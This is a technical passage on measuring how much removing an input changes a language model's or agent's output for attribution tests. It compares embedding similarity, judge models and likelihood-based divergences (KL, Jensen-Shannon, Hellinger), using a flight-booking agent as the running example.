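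Finally, the tester can ask a language model whether both outputs mean the same thing. The tester defines "the same" in the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore politeness and to treat any change of flight as a difference. If the model answers only yes or no, the divergence is 0 or 1, and the curve moves in steps as it does under exact match.

### Negation, numbers and names

Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement may need an entirely new sentence. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a check in a working agent system that should raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. It did worst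 on rewrites that weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should", or changed a quantity.

The 56 bad rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. A deletion curve has no alarm threshold but would use the same scores, so it would count the reversed drug instruction as a divergence of 0.04 and the least similar faithful rewrite as 0.13. An attribution could therefore gain more by giving its top rank to an input that affects only the wording than to the input that decides whether patients get the drug.

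Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured how common such errors are across 29 encoders. They started from pairs of paraphrases and altered one sentence so that its meaning changed but most of its structure stayed. The table gives the share of cases in which the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase did:

| Alteration | Altered sentence at least as close |
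|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

In longer text, a single "not" affects the similarity even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ by two harmless words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

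Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had closer vectors. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance) averaged 0.36, and the best encoder reached 0.50. In both encoders they examined in detail, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike as text. They also fitted a regression that could give more weight to the useful parts of the vectors. It raised the average correlation on held-out data only from 0.33 to 0.36, so recalibrating the score is unlikely to solve the problem.

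Encoders do better with replaced names. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for embeddings alone on Wikipedia text with swapped entities. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random pair of one kind above a random pair of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Switching to another kind of evaluator helps with only some changes. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) generated short texts from networks of facts, then removed or replaced either an entity or a relation between two entities. GPT-4o as a judge did better when a relation changed, for example from "increases effect" to "decreases effect". The encoder Sentence-T5-Base did better when an entity was missing or different, and BERTScore outperformed every judge on a set of biology facts. The judges date from 2024, so newer ones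 may do better. Entailment models are not a reliable fix either. In Frias's tests, one separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites with an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a second set from a separate authoring session.

### Two models in one curve

Each point on a semantic deletion curve depends on both the model under test, which produces a new output, and the evaluator model, which scores how much that output differs from the original. A flat stretch can therefore mean either that the removal changed nothing or that the evaluator did not detect the change.

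The tester can check the evaluator separately by scoring pairs of outputs with known differences, but the choice of pairs matters. Frias first compared reversals and paraphrases as people would naturally write them, so the reversals kept most of the original words and the paraphrases kept almost none. In 13 of 18 tests the AUROC was 0, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every paraphrase. When Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best encoders told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the deployed check stayed near chance. Some encoders therefore respond to a reversal, but differences in wording can outweigh it. These figures are rough because the test used only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording per task.

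General leaderboards are a weak guide for choosing an encoder. In tests by Li and colleagues, encoders scored from 0.50 to 0.87, and their ranking correlated at only 0.54 with the ranking on MTEB, a large collection of embedding benchmarks. Larger encoders are not always better either. Opitz and Michail found that the largest of three Qwen3 encoders, with 8 billion parameters, handled quantities slightly worse than the smallest, with 0.6 billion. The choice of encoder can also affect whether a change passes a significance test.

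The evaluator and the model under test can be the same network. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, for example, used DistilBART, a small summariser, both as the model to be explained and as the auxiliary model for BARTScore. A model that tends to ignore a certain kind of detail may do so both when it writes the summary and when it scores the change.

### Narrow scales and long outputs

Encoders differ in how much of the cosine scale they use. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the average cosine distance between all the sentences in a corpus. It was about 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet, although the three perform similarly in practical tasks. A divergence of 0.1 is therefore half the average distance between two sentences for e5-large, but an eighth of it for all-mpnet. Dividing each divergence by the encoder's average makes scores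 from different encoders easier to compare. With a single encoder, this does not change the ranking of attributions, because it scales every area by the same factor.

Encoders also accept only a limited number of tokens, and software often cuts off the rest without warning. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports that agent trajectories often run to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. An encoder with an 8,000-token limit would process at most 8% of such a trajectory. If a removal changes only the final booking, after the cutoff, the measured divergence is exactly 0, whatever the agent books.

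Position also affects how much text within the input limit contributes to the embedding. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the vector of a full text with the vectors of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one data set, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists the training data and the truncation of long inputs as suspected causes. Agents tend to take their most consequential actions, such as paying or sending a message, late in a trajectory, so this bias makes changes to those actions harder to detect.

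Dilution remains a problem even if the encoder reads everything evenly. Suppose it averages *k* vectors of length 1, one for each action, and a removal changes one of them. Let *δ* be the cosine distance between the old and the new version of that action, and *C* the mean cosine distance between the actions of the trajectory. If the average vector keeps its length, the divergence of the whole trajectory is

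$$D = \frac{\delta}{k^2\left(1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C\right)}.$$

Gao and colleagues derive the term in brackets, which is the squared length of the average vector. With *C* = 0.5, changing one of four actions gives *δ*/10, and changing one of forty gives *δ*/820. Edit distance also shrinks with length, but only from 1/4 to 1/40.

Real encoders do more than average, so the formula is an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested the averaging assumption by encoding ten sentences together and separately. As their theory predicts, the more the sentences differed, the further the joint vector lay from their separate vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Agent trajectories may be a particularly bad case. *ReCast* (2026) finds that the steps within one trajectory have very similar text embeddings, which makes *C* small and brings the divergence close to *δ*/*k*².

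BERTScore and BARTScore average over tokens, so they dilute a single change by a factor closer to 1/*k*. If the probability of one digit falls from 0.9 to 0.001, BARTScore drops by 0.34 in a 20-token output and by 0.034 in a 200-token output. To use embeddings on a long trajectory, a tester can encode each action separately, align the two lists as edit distance does, and weight each substitution by the embedding distance. One changed action then contributes *δ*/*k*.

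### A12 against A21

In the flight booking, the comparison again depends on whether the change from A12 to A21, *D*(−*u*₂), is larger than the change of two tools, *D*(−*u*₁). No published result shows which is larger under cosine similarity. A flight number combines a name, which encoders handle fairly well, with a string of digits, which they handle badly. The tester therefore has to compute both distances with the encoder that will produce the curve.

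The answer also depends on how the tester records the trajectory. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) encodes agent runs in several formats, including a plain list of actions, much like the trajectories in the booking example, and a summary by a language model that keeps the procedure but drops references to specific objects. Such a summary would also drop the flight number, so *D*(−*u*₂) could be 0.

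Two control pairs help to interpret the result. The first replaces "book A12" with "reserve A12", which should barely matter. The second replaces A12 with a flight number that shares no characters with it, such as B73. If the rewording produces a larger divergence than the change to A21, the encoder is unsuitable for this test. If B73 produces a much larger divergence than A21, the measure reflects how similar the flight numbers look, since both flights are equally wrong.

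For an entailment model, the tester should turn each action into a sentence, such as "the agent booked flight A12", because these models are trained on ordinary sentences. For a judge model, the prompt should state whether the flight number matters. If the prompt also states which flight the user wanted, the judge will grade whether the agent succeeded instead of comparing the two trajectories.

### When a paraphrase should not count as change

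Supporters of semantic measures can reply that some errors are acceptable in exchange for ignoring harmless rewordings. This is a good argument if a person reads the output for its content, as with a summary of a news article, and the tester wants to know which inputs determined that content.

A measure that ignores wording is a poor choice if the removed input was about wording. An instruction to write politely, keep the answer short or use British spelling may change only the form of the output, and the measure would then give that instruction no importance. The measure is also a poor choice if a program reads the output, since a program may accept one phrasing and reject another. In a contract or a safety rule, replacing "must" with "should" can look like a paraphrase and still change what people have to do.

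The argument also depends on the measure ignoring paraphrase. In Frias's comparison of naturally written rewrites, a full restatement moved the vector further than a reversal of meaning in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When word overlap was equal, the reversal moved it further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Outputs on a deletion curve can differ in both ways, since one removal may lead the model to rephrase everything and another may change a single word. The paraphrase can then lower cosine similarity more than the one-word change does.

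### Attribution tools that need only text

Several attribution tools use a text comparison as their explanation target. TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores each word of a prompt. It runs the model on the full prompt, on every version with one word missing, and on a random sample of other subsets of the words, then compares each response with the response to the full prompt. A word's score is the average similarity over subsets that contain it minus the average over subsets that don't.

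The paper calls these scores Shapley values, after a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. A Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, whereas a plain difference of averages over random subsets gives each individual subset the same weight, which is closer to a related quantity called the Banzhaf value.

TokenSHAP computes cosine similarity on TF-IDF vectors, not encoder embeddings. These vectors count the words in a response and give rare words more weight, so a paraphrase with new words looks like a large change, much as it does under n-gram overlap. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words got low scores. The real words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average, compared with a gap of 0.019 for scores from a prompted language model and 0.017 for random scores. Random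 scores should show no gap, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies the idea to an agent's tools and replaces TF-IDF with text-embedding-3-large. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. Horovicz takes this as confirmation that the scores are faithful. But the method had already used the same similarity measure, and the effect of removing each single tool, to compute the scores. A test with a different measure would be more convincing. AgentSHAP also compares only final responses, so a tool that changes how the agent reaches an answer, but not the answer itself, gets a low score.

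The SHAP library, a widely used attribution package, has a mode for summarisation services that return only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found from its code that this mode feeds the new summary to an auxiliary summariser and computes the log-odds of each token in the original summary. Averaging these over the tokens gives nearly the same measure as BARTScore. The same researchers' tool, MExGen, offers this option alongside cosine similarity (with the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2), BERTScore, BARTScore and two-way entailment, and the attributions depend on which one the user picks. BERTScore and entailment gave different results even though both used DeBERTa, so the comparison rule matters as well as the underlying model.

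### Embeddings of actions and agent states

Gill and colleagues embed whole agent runs, encoding each action and observation separately so that a trajectory becomes a path through the embedding space. They generated 50 runs per task with each of three models and tested whether the vectors could be used to predict success. The simplest method averages all vectors of a run and compares the result, by cosine similarity, with the average successful run and the average failed one. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.90 across three benchmarks, and the best classifier fitted to a single task reached 0.95.

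Averaging therefore dilutes information about the outcome but does not erase it. However, these classifiers were trained to separate success from failure on about 33 labelled runs of the same task, whereas a cosine between two trajectories uses no labels. Gill and colleagues also left out tasks on which all ten trial runs succeeded or all failed. If a tester has labelled runs, the change in the predicted chance of success could serve as a divergence measure, though it would reflect changes in the outcome rather than in the steps taken to reach it.

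An average also loses the order of events. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) notes this problem for coding agents and adds separate vectors for the start, middle and end of a run. A trained representation can separate runs better than a general text encoder. On one of its data sets, *ReCast* reports a separation score of 0.59 for its trained step vectors, compared with 0.17 for the best untrained alternative.

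For agents that move through space, *BIT-Nav* (2026) converts each movement into seven geometric features and trains a small network to turn the sequence into a vector. It uses no text, so wording cannot affect the result. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) also avoids text encoders, describing each agent by the log-probabilities it assigns to the actions in a shared set of reference trajectories. Across eight models, the distances between these descriptions followed roughly the same order as the KL divergence between the models' trajectories.

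## Sequence likelihood and KL divergence

The model under test assigns a probability to every output it could generate. A tester with access to those probabilities can measure directly how much a removal changes them, without needing a second model to compare texts.

### The drop in log-probability

Let *x* be the intact input, *x*′ the input after the removal, and *y*⁰ the original output, with *T* tokens. Re-scoring gives the summed drop in log-probability,

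$$\Delta = \log P(y^0\mid x)-\log P(y^0\mid x') = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y^0_t\mid x,\,y^0_{<t})}{p(y^0_t\mid x',\,y^0_{<t})}.$$

Each term compares the probability of one token under the two inputs, given the same earlier tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a drop of 1 nat means the output is about 2.7 times less probable. If a removal cuts the probability of the flight number in a 40-token reply from 0.90 to 0.009 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, the summed drop is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the length-averaged drop, Δ/*T*, is 0.12.

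On a single output, the sum and the average always rank attributions the same way, because the tester re-scores the same *T* tokens at every step of the curve. The choice matters when the tester combines results from many tasks. The sum gives long outputs more weight, while the average barely changes when a long reply contains one wrong flight number. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots the length-averaged version, converted back to a probability, for models that read images as well as text.

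The drop can be negative. Removing a misleading sentence may make the original output more probable, in which case the deletion curve falls below zero.

Re-scoring also lets the model copy from the original output. Suppose the agent wrote "A12 is the best match" before it booked A12. Removing *u*₂ makes the first "A12" much less probable, but the model can predict the second one from the first, so the booking adds almost nothing to the drop in likelihood. A tester who re-scores only the booking would conclude that *u*₂ hardly mattered. Nguyen used integrated gradients on short answers to 120 questions to measure how much a model's predictions depend on its own earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%.

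### The KL divergence as an average drop

Write *P* for the distribution of outputs on the intact input and *P*′ for the distribution on the perturbed one. The sequence-level KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P'(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}\right].$$

The log ratio in the expectation is the summed drop for the output *y*, so if the tester sampled *y*⁰ from *P*, its drop Δ is a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence. Averaging the drops of several sampled outputs gives a better estimate. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models with human feedback uses this calculation to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* describes the KL divergence as extra code length, which here is the extra length needed to encode the original outputs with a code designed for the perturbed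 ones.

The output has to be sampled from the agent's original distribution. Suppose the agent chooses A12 with probability 0.9 and A21 with 0.1, and after the removal it chooses each with probability 0.5. The drop in log-likelihood is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if the sampled output contains A12 and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 if it contains A21. The average drop, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.37, which is the KL divergence. A tester who always decodes the most probable output gets 0.59, which is correct for A12 but overstates the divergence between the distributions.

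The example also shows that a single drop can be negative, although the KL divergence never is. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

### One divergence per step

The sequence-level divergence is a sum of smaller divergences, one for each token. To derive this, take the expectation of the *t*-th term in the log ratio. It depends only on the first *t* tokens, so one can average in two stages, first over token *t* with the earlier tokens fixed, and then over the earlier tokens. The first stage gives

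$$\sum_v p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\log\frac{p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{p(v\mid x',\,y_{<t})},$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Adding up the steps gives the chain rule,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) treats the end of the text as one more symbol, so the formula also covers outputs of different lengths.

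Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the divergence never decreases as an output gets longer. An average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. Plotting the terms separately shows where in the output the removed input mattered.

The earlier tokens in each term come from the original condition, so what the perturbed agent does after leaving the original agent's paths does not affect KL(*P*‖*P*′).

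### Agents and their environment

For an agent, a trajectory *τ* contains actions *a*ₜ and observations *o*ₜ, and the environment produces the observations. Let *h*ₜ be everything that happened before step *t*, *π* the agent's probability of an action and *E* the environment's probability of an observation. Then

$$P(\tau\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid x,h_t)\;E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The tester usually doesn't know *E*. There is no way to write down the probability that a website returns a particular page. But if the removal affects only what the agent reads, the environment responds to the same actions in the same way, and *E* appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

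$$\log\frac{P(\tau\mid x)}{P(\tau\mid x')}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,h_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid x',h_t)}.$$

The tester therefore sums the log ratios of the tokens the agent wrote and leaves out the observation tokens. The observations must stay in the context because the agent's next action depends on them. A language model also assigns probabilities to the text of a tool result, but these estimate what the model would have written there and are unrelated to *E*. Including them would add a spurious term for every page or file the agent opened.

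*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation for agents and counts internal reasoning as an action, along with tool calls. The agent samples its reasoning too, so if the tester leaves out the reasoning tokens, the sum no longer estimates the divergence between whole trajectories.

The environment terms do not cancel if the removal changes the environment. Hiding a file's contents from the agent's context is safe, but deleting the file from the disk changes what later commands return. The same problem arises if a second language model plays the customer and reads the instruction that the tester removed.

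### Two directions and infinite values

KL(*P*‖*P*′) and KL(*P*′‖*P*) generally differ. KL(*P*‖*P*′) is large if the removal makes the original behaviour improbable, while KL(*P*′‖*P*) is large if the removal introduces behaviour that the model almost never shows on the original input. To estimate KL(*P*′‖*P*), the tester runs the model on the perturbed input and re-scores the new outputs under the original input.

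In the table, we assume that the original agent books A12 with probability 0.999 and A21 otherwise. The last two columns contain bounded measures, which we define in the next part.

| Probability of A12 after removal | KL(*P*‖*P*′) | KL(*P*′‖*P*) | Jensen–Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 0 | infinite | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

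KL(*P*‖*P*′) is the natural choice for a deletion curve, which usually tests how much of the original behaviour survives, and it needs no runs beyond the original ones. A tester who worries about new and harmful actions, such as payments that the original agent never made, should also compute KL(*P*′‖*P*).

Ordinary sampling methods can produce an infinite value. Top-*p* sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. If the original output contains a token that falls outside this set under the perturbed input, *P*′(*y*⁰) is zero and the drop is infinite. If each token has a 0.5% chance of falling outside, a 200-token output has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

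At temperature 0, KL divergence is 0 if the two outputs are identical and infinite if they differ, so it contains the same information as exact match.

The usual remedy is to re-score with the full probabilities, before truncation, since these are always above zero unless rounding makes them zero. To estimate a KL divergence this way, the tester should also draw the original outputs from the full distribution. The estimate then describes the untruncated model, which may produce odd tokens that the deployed agent never would.

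### Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, *M* = (*P* + *P*′)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P')=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,M).$$

*M* is above zero wherever *P* or *P*′ is, so neither KL term can be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (1 bit), when the distributions have no outputs in common. Swapping *P* and *P*′ doesn't change it.

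Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, chose Jensen–Shannon divergence to find the sentence in a set of retrieved documents that led a model to its answer. They argue against KL divergence because it becomes very large when the perturbed model gives a token almost no probability. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is the same whether 5% of the probability moves among rare tokens or away from the most likely one. The Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every pair of tokens, and there is no standard way to define one for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. In their comparison on one question-answering data set with four models, Jensen–Shannon gave the best balance of accuracy and computation.

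The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities,

$$H(P,P')=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{P'(y)}\Big)^2},$$

and runs from 0 to 1. Expanding the square gives

$$1-H^2=\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)P'(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sqrt{\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}}\right],$$

so the tester can estimate it from original outputs and their re-scored probabilities, without new runs. The variance of the quantity in brackets is at most 1. The same outputs are enough for the sequence-level Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *r* = *P*′(*y*)/*P*(*y*), it equals

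$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P')=\ln 2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\ln(1+r)+r\ln\left(1+\tfrac1r\right)\right].$$

Neither measure has a chain rule in which the steps add up. Li and colleagues sum the Jensen–Shannon divergences of the next-token distributions. This sum is a reasonable measure, but it isn't the divergence between the distributions of whole answers. It also isn't bounded by 1 bit, and could reach 50 bits for an answer of 50 tokens.

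### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can add up *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*P*′(*y*)) over every possible text, so the tester has to estimate the KL divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators that use only the probabilities of the sampled outputs. With *r* = *P*′(*y*)/*P*(*y*) as before, they are

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r.$$

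The first, *k*₁, is the plain log ratio, which has the correct average but can be negative for a single sample. The second, *k*₂, uses the square of the log ratio, so it is never negative, but it is somewhat biased. The third, *k*₃, adds *r* − 1 to *k*₁. This leaves the average unchanged because *r* averages 1 under *P*, since the probabilities in *P*′ sum to 1. It reduces the noise because *r* is large exactly when *k*₁ is very negative. Schulman simulated two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.5 and found a standard deviation of 2 times the true value for *k*₁ and 1.7 times for *k*₃. At a true divergence of 0.005, the ratios were 20 and 1.42.

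Whether this advantage holds for long texts depends on the size of the divergence. The log ratio of a long output is a sum of many small terms, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation. Let its mean be *D*, the KL divergence, and its variance *s*². The average of *r* = e^(−*k*₁) is then e^(−*D* + *s*²/2). Since this average must be 1, *s*² has to equal 2*D*. In the normal case, the divergence therefore determines its own sampling noise. With *M* samples, the standard error of the plain estimate is

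$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2D}{M}},$$

so at *D* = 5 nats and *M* = 10 it is exactly 1. The tester would report something like 5 ± 2 as a 95% interval. With one original trajectory the standard error is 3.2.

The same assumption gives an average of *D* + *D*²/2 for *k*₂ and a variance of e^(2*D*) − 1 − 2*D* for *k*₃. The formulas agree with Schulman's simulations apart from rounding, and they can be extended to larger divergences:

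| True *D* (nats) | Standard deviation of *k*₁ | Average of *k*₂ | Standard deviation of *k*₂ | Standard deviation of *k*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 148 |

Above about 0.63 nats, *k*₃ is noisier than the plain log ratio. At 5 nats it is useless, because a few rare outputs that are far more probable under the perturbed input dominate its average.

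Amini and colleagues propose a different way to reduce the noise. Their Rao–Blackwellised estimator samples outputs from the original condition but uses only their earlier tokens, and computes the divergence at each step exactly over the whole vocabulary:

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{RB}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x',y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for A12, the log ratio is either 0.59 or −1.61, depending on the sampled token, while the exact calculation always gives 0.37. The estimate still varies because the earlier tokens differ between samples. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate, and the result can't be negative. The exact calculation requires the probabilities of all tokens, while *k*₁ to *k*₃ need only those of the sampled ones.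 The extra computation is small because the model produces the full distribution at each step anyway.

They measured the gain with a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. This compares two models on one prompt and not one model on two prompts, but the mathematics is the same. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation over 512 prompts:

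| Estimator | 1 sample | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| *k*₃ on whole sequences | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The exact steps roughly halve the variance, so the tester needs about half as many samples, but one trajectory still doesn't give a precise measurement. If the deviations are for the average over 512 independent prompts, the plain estimate for one prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6. The normal approximation predicts √(2 × 6.76), or 3.7.

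Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of *k*₃ to numerical instability, but rare outputs may also contribute. If the sample misses the few outputs with a huge *r*, the average of *r* − 1 falls below zero, and the estimate can be as much as 1 nat too low.

Applying *k*₃ to each token and summing the results avoids most of this problem, since the divergence at a single step is usually small. *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page in PyTorch's documentation, describes such a function and states that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are samples from the distribution itself. On tokens from any other source, the result estimates neither of the two KL divergences. The method is therefore unsuitable for greedy outputs and for outputs drawn with top-*p* sampling but re-scored with the full probabilities.

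### How much the behaviour can change

A divergence of 5 nats says little to someone who wants to know whether the agent still books the right flight. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, provides a link. For any event *S* that depends on the trajectory, such as success at the task,

$$|P(S)-P'(S)|\le\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}.$$

If *D* = 0.02, the success rate can change by at most 0.10, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time still succeeds at least 70% of the time after the removal. The inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, where the right-hand side reaches 1, because no probability can change by more than 1. If *D* = 5, for example, the right-hand side is 1.58.

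If an agent always succeeds on the intact input, its success rate after the removal is at least e^(−*D*), which is a tighter limit. This minimum is 98% at *D* = 0.02 but only 0.7% at *D* = 5.

A small divergence is therefore strong evidence that the removed input did not affect success or anything else that can be determined from the trajectory. This evidence is hard to get for long runs, because staying within 0.02 nats over 10,000 tokens requires an average divergence of at most two millionths of a nat per token. The estimate must also be precise. At *D* = 0.02, averaging the plain log ratio over ten samples gives a standard error of 0.06, three times the divergence itself, while *k*₃ gives about 0.009.

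The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large divergence doesn't show that success changed. Suppose a removed instruction told the agent to call the customer "traveller". Without it, the probability of "traveller" at its first appearance falls from 0.99 to 0.01, which adds 4.6 nats to the drop, but the agent still books the same flight. If another removal reduces the probability of the correct flight from 0.99 to 0.50, the drop is only 0.7 nats, although half of the bookings are now wrong.

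### Confidence in the flight booking

The agent in the flight-booking example is deterministic, so each of the three removals gives an infinite KL divergence and the measure can't distinguish method A from method B. To get finite values, suppose instead that at each step the agent takes its usual action with probability 0.98 and the alternative with probability 0.02.

If a removal reverses these probabilities for an action, the original action's log-probability falls by ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 nats. Removing *u*₁ affects two tools and removing *u*₂ affects one flight number, so the total drops are 7.78 and 3.89 nats. Method B therefore ranks higher, as it does under edit distance. But the agent may be less certain after one removal than after the other. Without *u*₁, it might choose each tool with probability 0.5. The log-probability of each of the two original actions would then fall by only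 ln(0.98/0.50) = 0.67 nats.

| Behaviour after the removals | Δ(−*u*₁) | Δ(−*u*₂) | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm switch to other tools and to A21 | 7.78 | 3.89 | 4.86 | 6.81 |
| No preference between tools, firm switch to A21 | 1.35 | 3.89 | 3.26 | 1.98 |

In both rows, *u*₂ determines which flight the agent books and *u*₁ doesn't. Which of the two scores higher changes because the agent's confidence in its choice of tools changes. Likelihood weights each action by how improbable it has become, regardless of whether it leads to the wrong flight.

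### Likelihood in attribution methods and tests

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) was among the first papers to adapt faithfulness tests from classifiers to text generators. Its attribution method replaces a random 30% of the context tokens with a second model's guesses and measures how much the next word's probability falls. It then raises the replaced tokens' scores accordingly and repeats this many times.

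The ReAGent paper first tried the drop in one particular word's probability as its evaluation measure. This failed because almost any perturbation pushed that probability close to zero, so the drop was about equal to the original probability whichever tokens were removed. The paper switched to the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary and used it to compute two faithfulness scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. In tests on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the ReAGent method had the highest average score in 17 of 18 comparisons.

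For longer texts, Zhao and Shan evaluated every fifth token and called the average "sequence-level faithfulness". This average is not the Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole texts. It would also miss most of the effect if the removed input determined a single word, since four out of five tokens are skipped. Evaluating every token avoids this problem but takes more computation.

Li and colleagues remove each sentence of the context in turn, re-score the original answer, and sum the Jensen–Shannon divergences of the next-token distributions over every token of the answer. In their example, a model answers "A mosquito has two wings", and removing the relevant sentence has its largest effect at the word "two". A measure restricted to every fifth token could easily miss that word.

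Across three question-answering data sets and four models, this method identified the relevant sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods. The data sets define the relevant sentence as the one that supports the answer, so the test doesn't directly measure which sentence the model used. A model may already know the answer, such as how many wings a mosquito has, without reading it in the passage. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the median noise by their account. This is better than naming a sentence every time, though the cut-off would need checking for each new model and answer length.

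Yuan and colleagues use the summed drop to find out how much a response depends on the image and how much on the text. Let *D*_I be the drop when they mask the whole image, *D*_T the drop for the text, and *D*_IT the drop for both. The share of the image is

$$\phi_{\mathrm{I}}=\tfrac12\,(D_{\mathrm{I}}+D_{\mathrm{IT}}-D_{\mathrm{T}}),$$

the average of its effect when the text is present and when the text is already missing. This matters when the two contain the same information. If either one is enough for the answer, masking only the image produces hardly any drop, and a test that removes one input at a time would give both an importance near zero.

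For agents, Qian and colleagues re-score one action and keep the rest of the trajectory as context. They first reveal the history piece by piece and record how much each new message or tool result raises the log-probability of the action. Within the pieces that raise it most, they score each sentence *s* by two quantities. The "drop" is the loss of log-probability when they remove *s* from the context *C*, and the "hold" is the log-probability given *s* alone minus that given all of *C*. When they add the two, the log-probability under the full context cancels:

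$$\text{score}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s).$$

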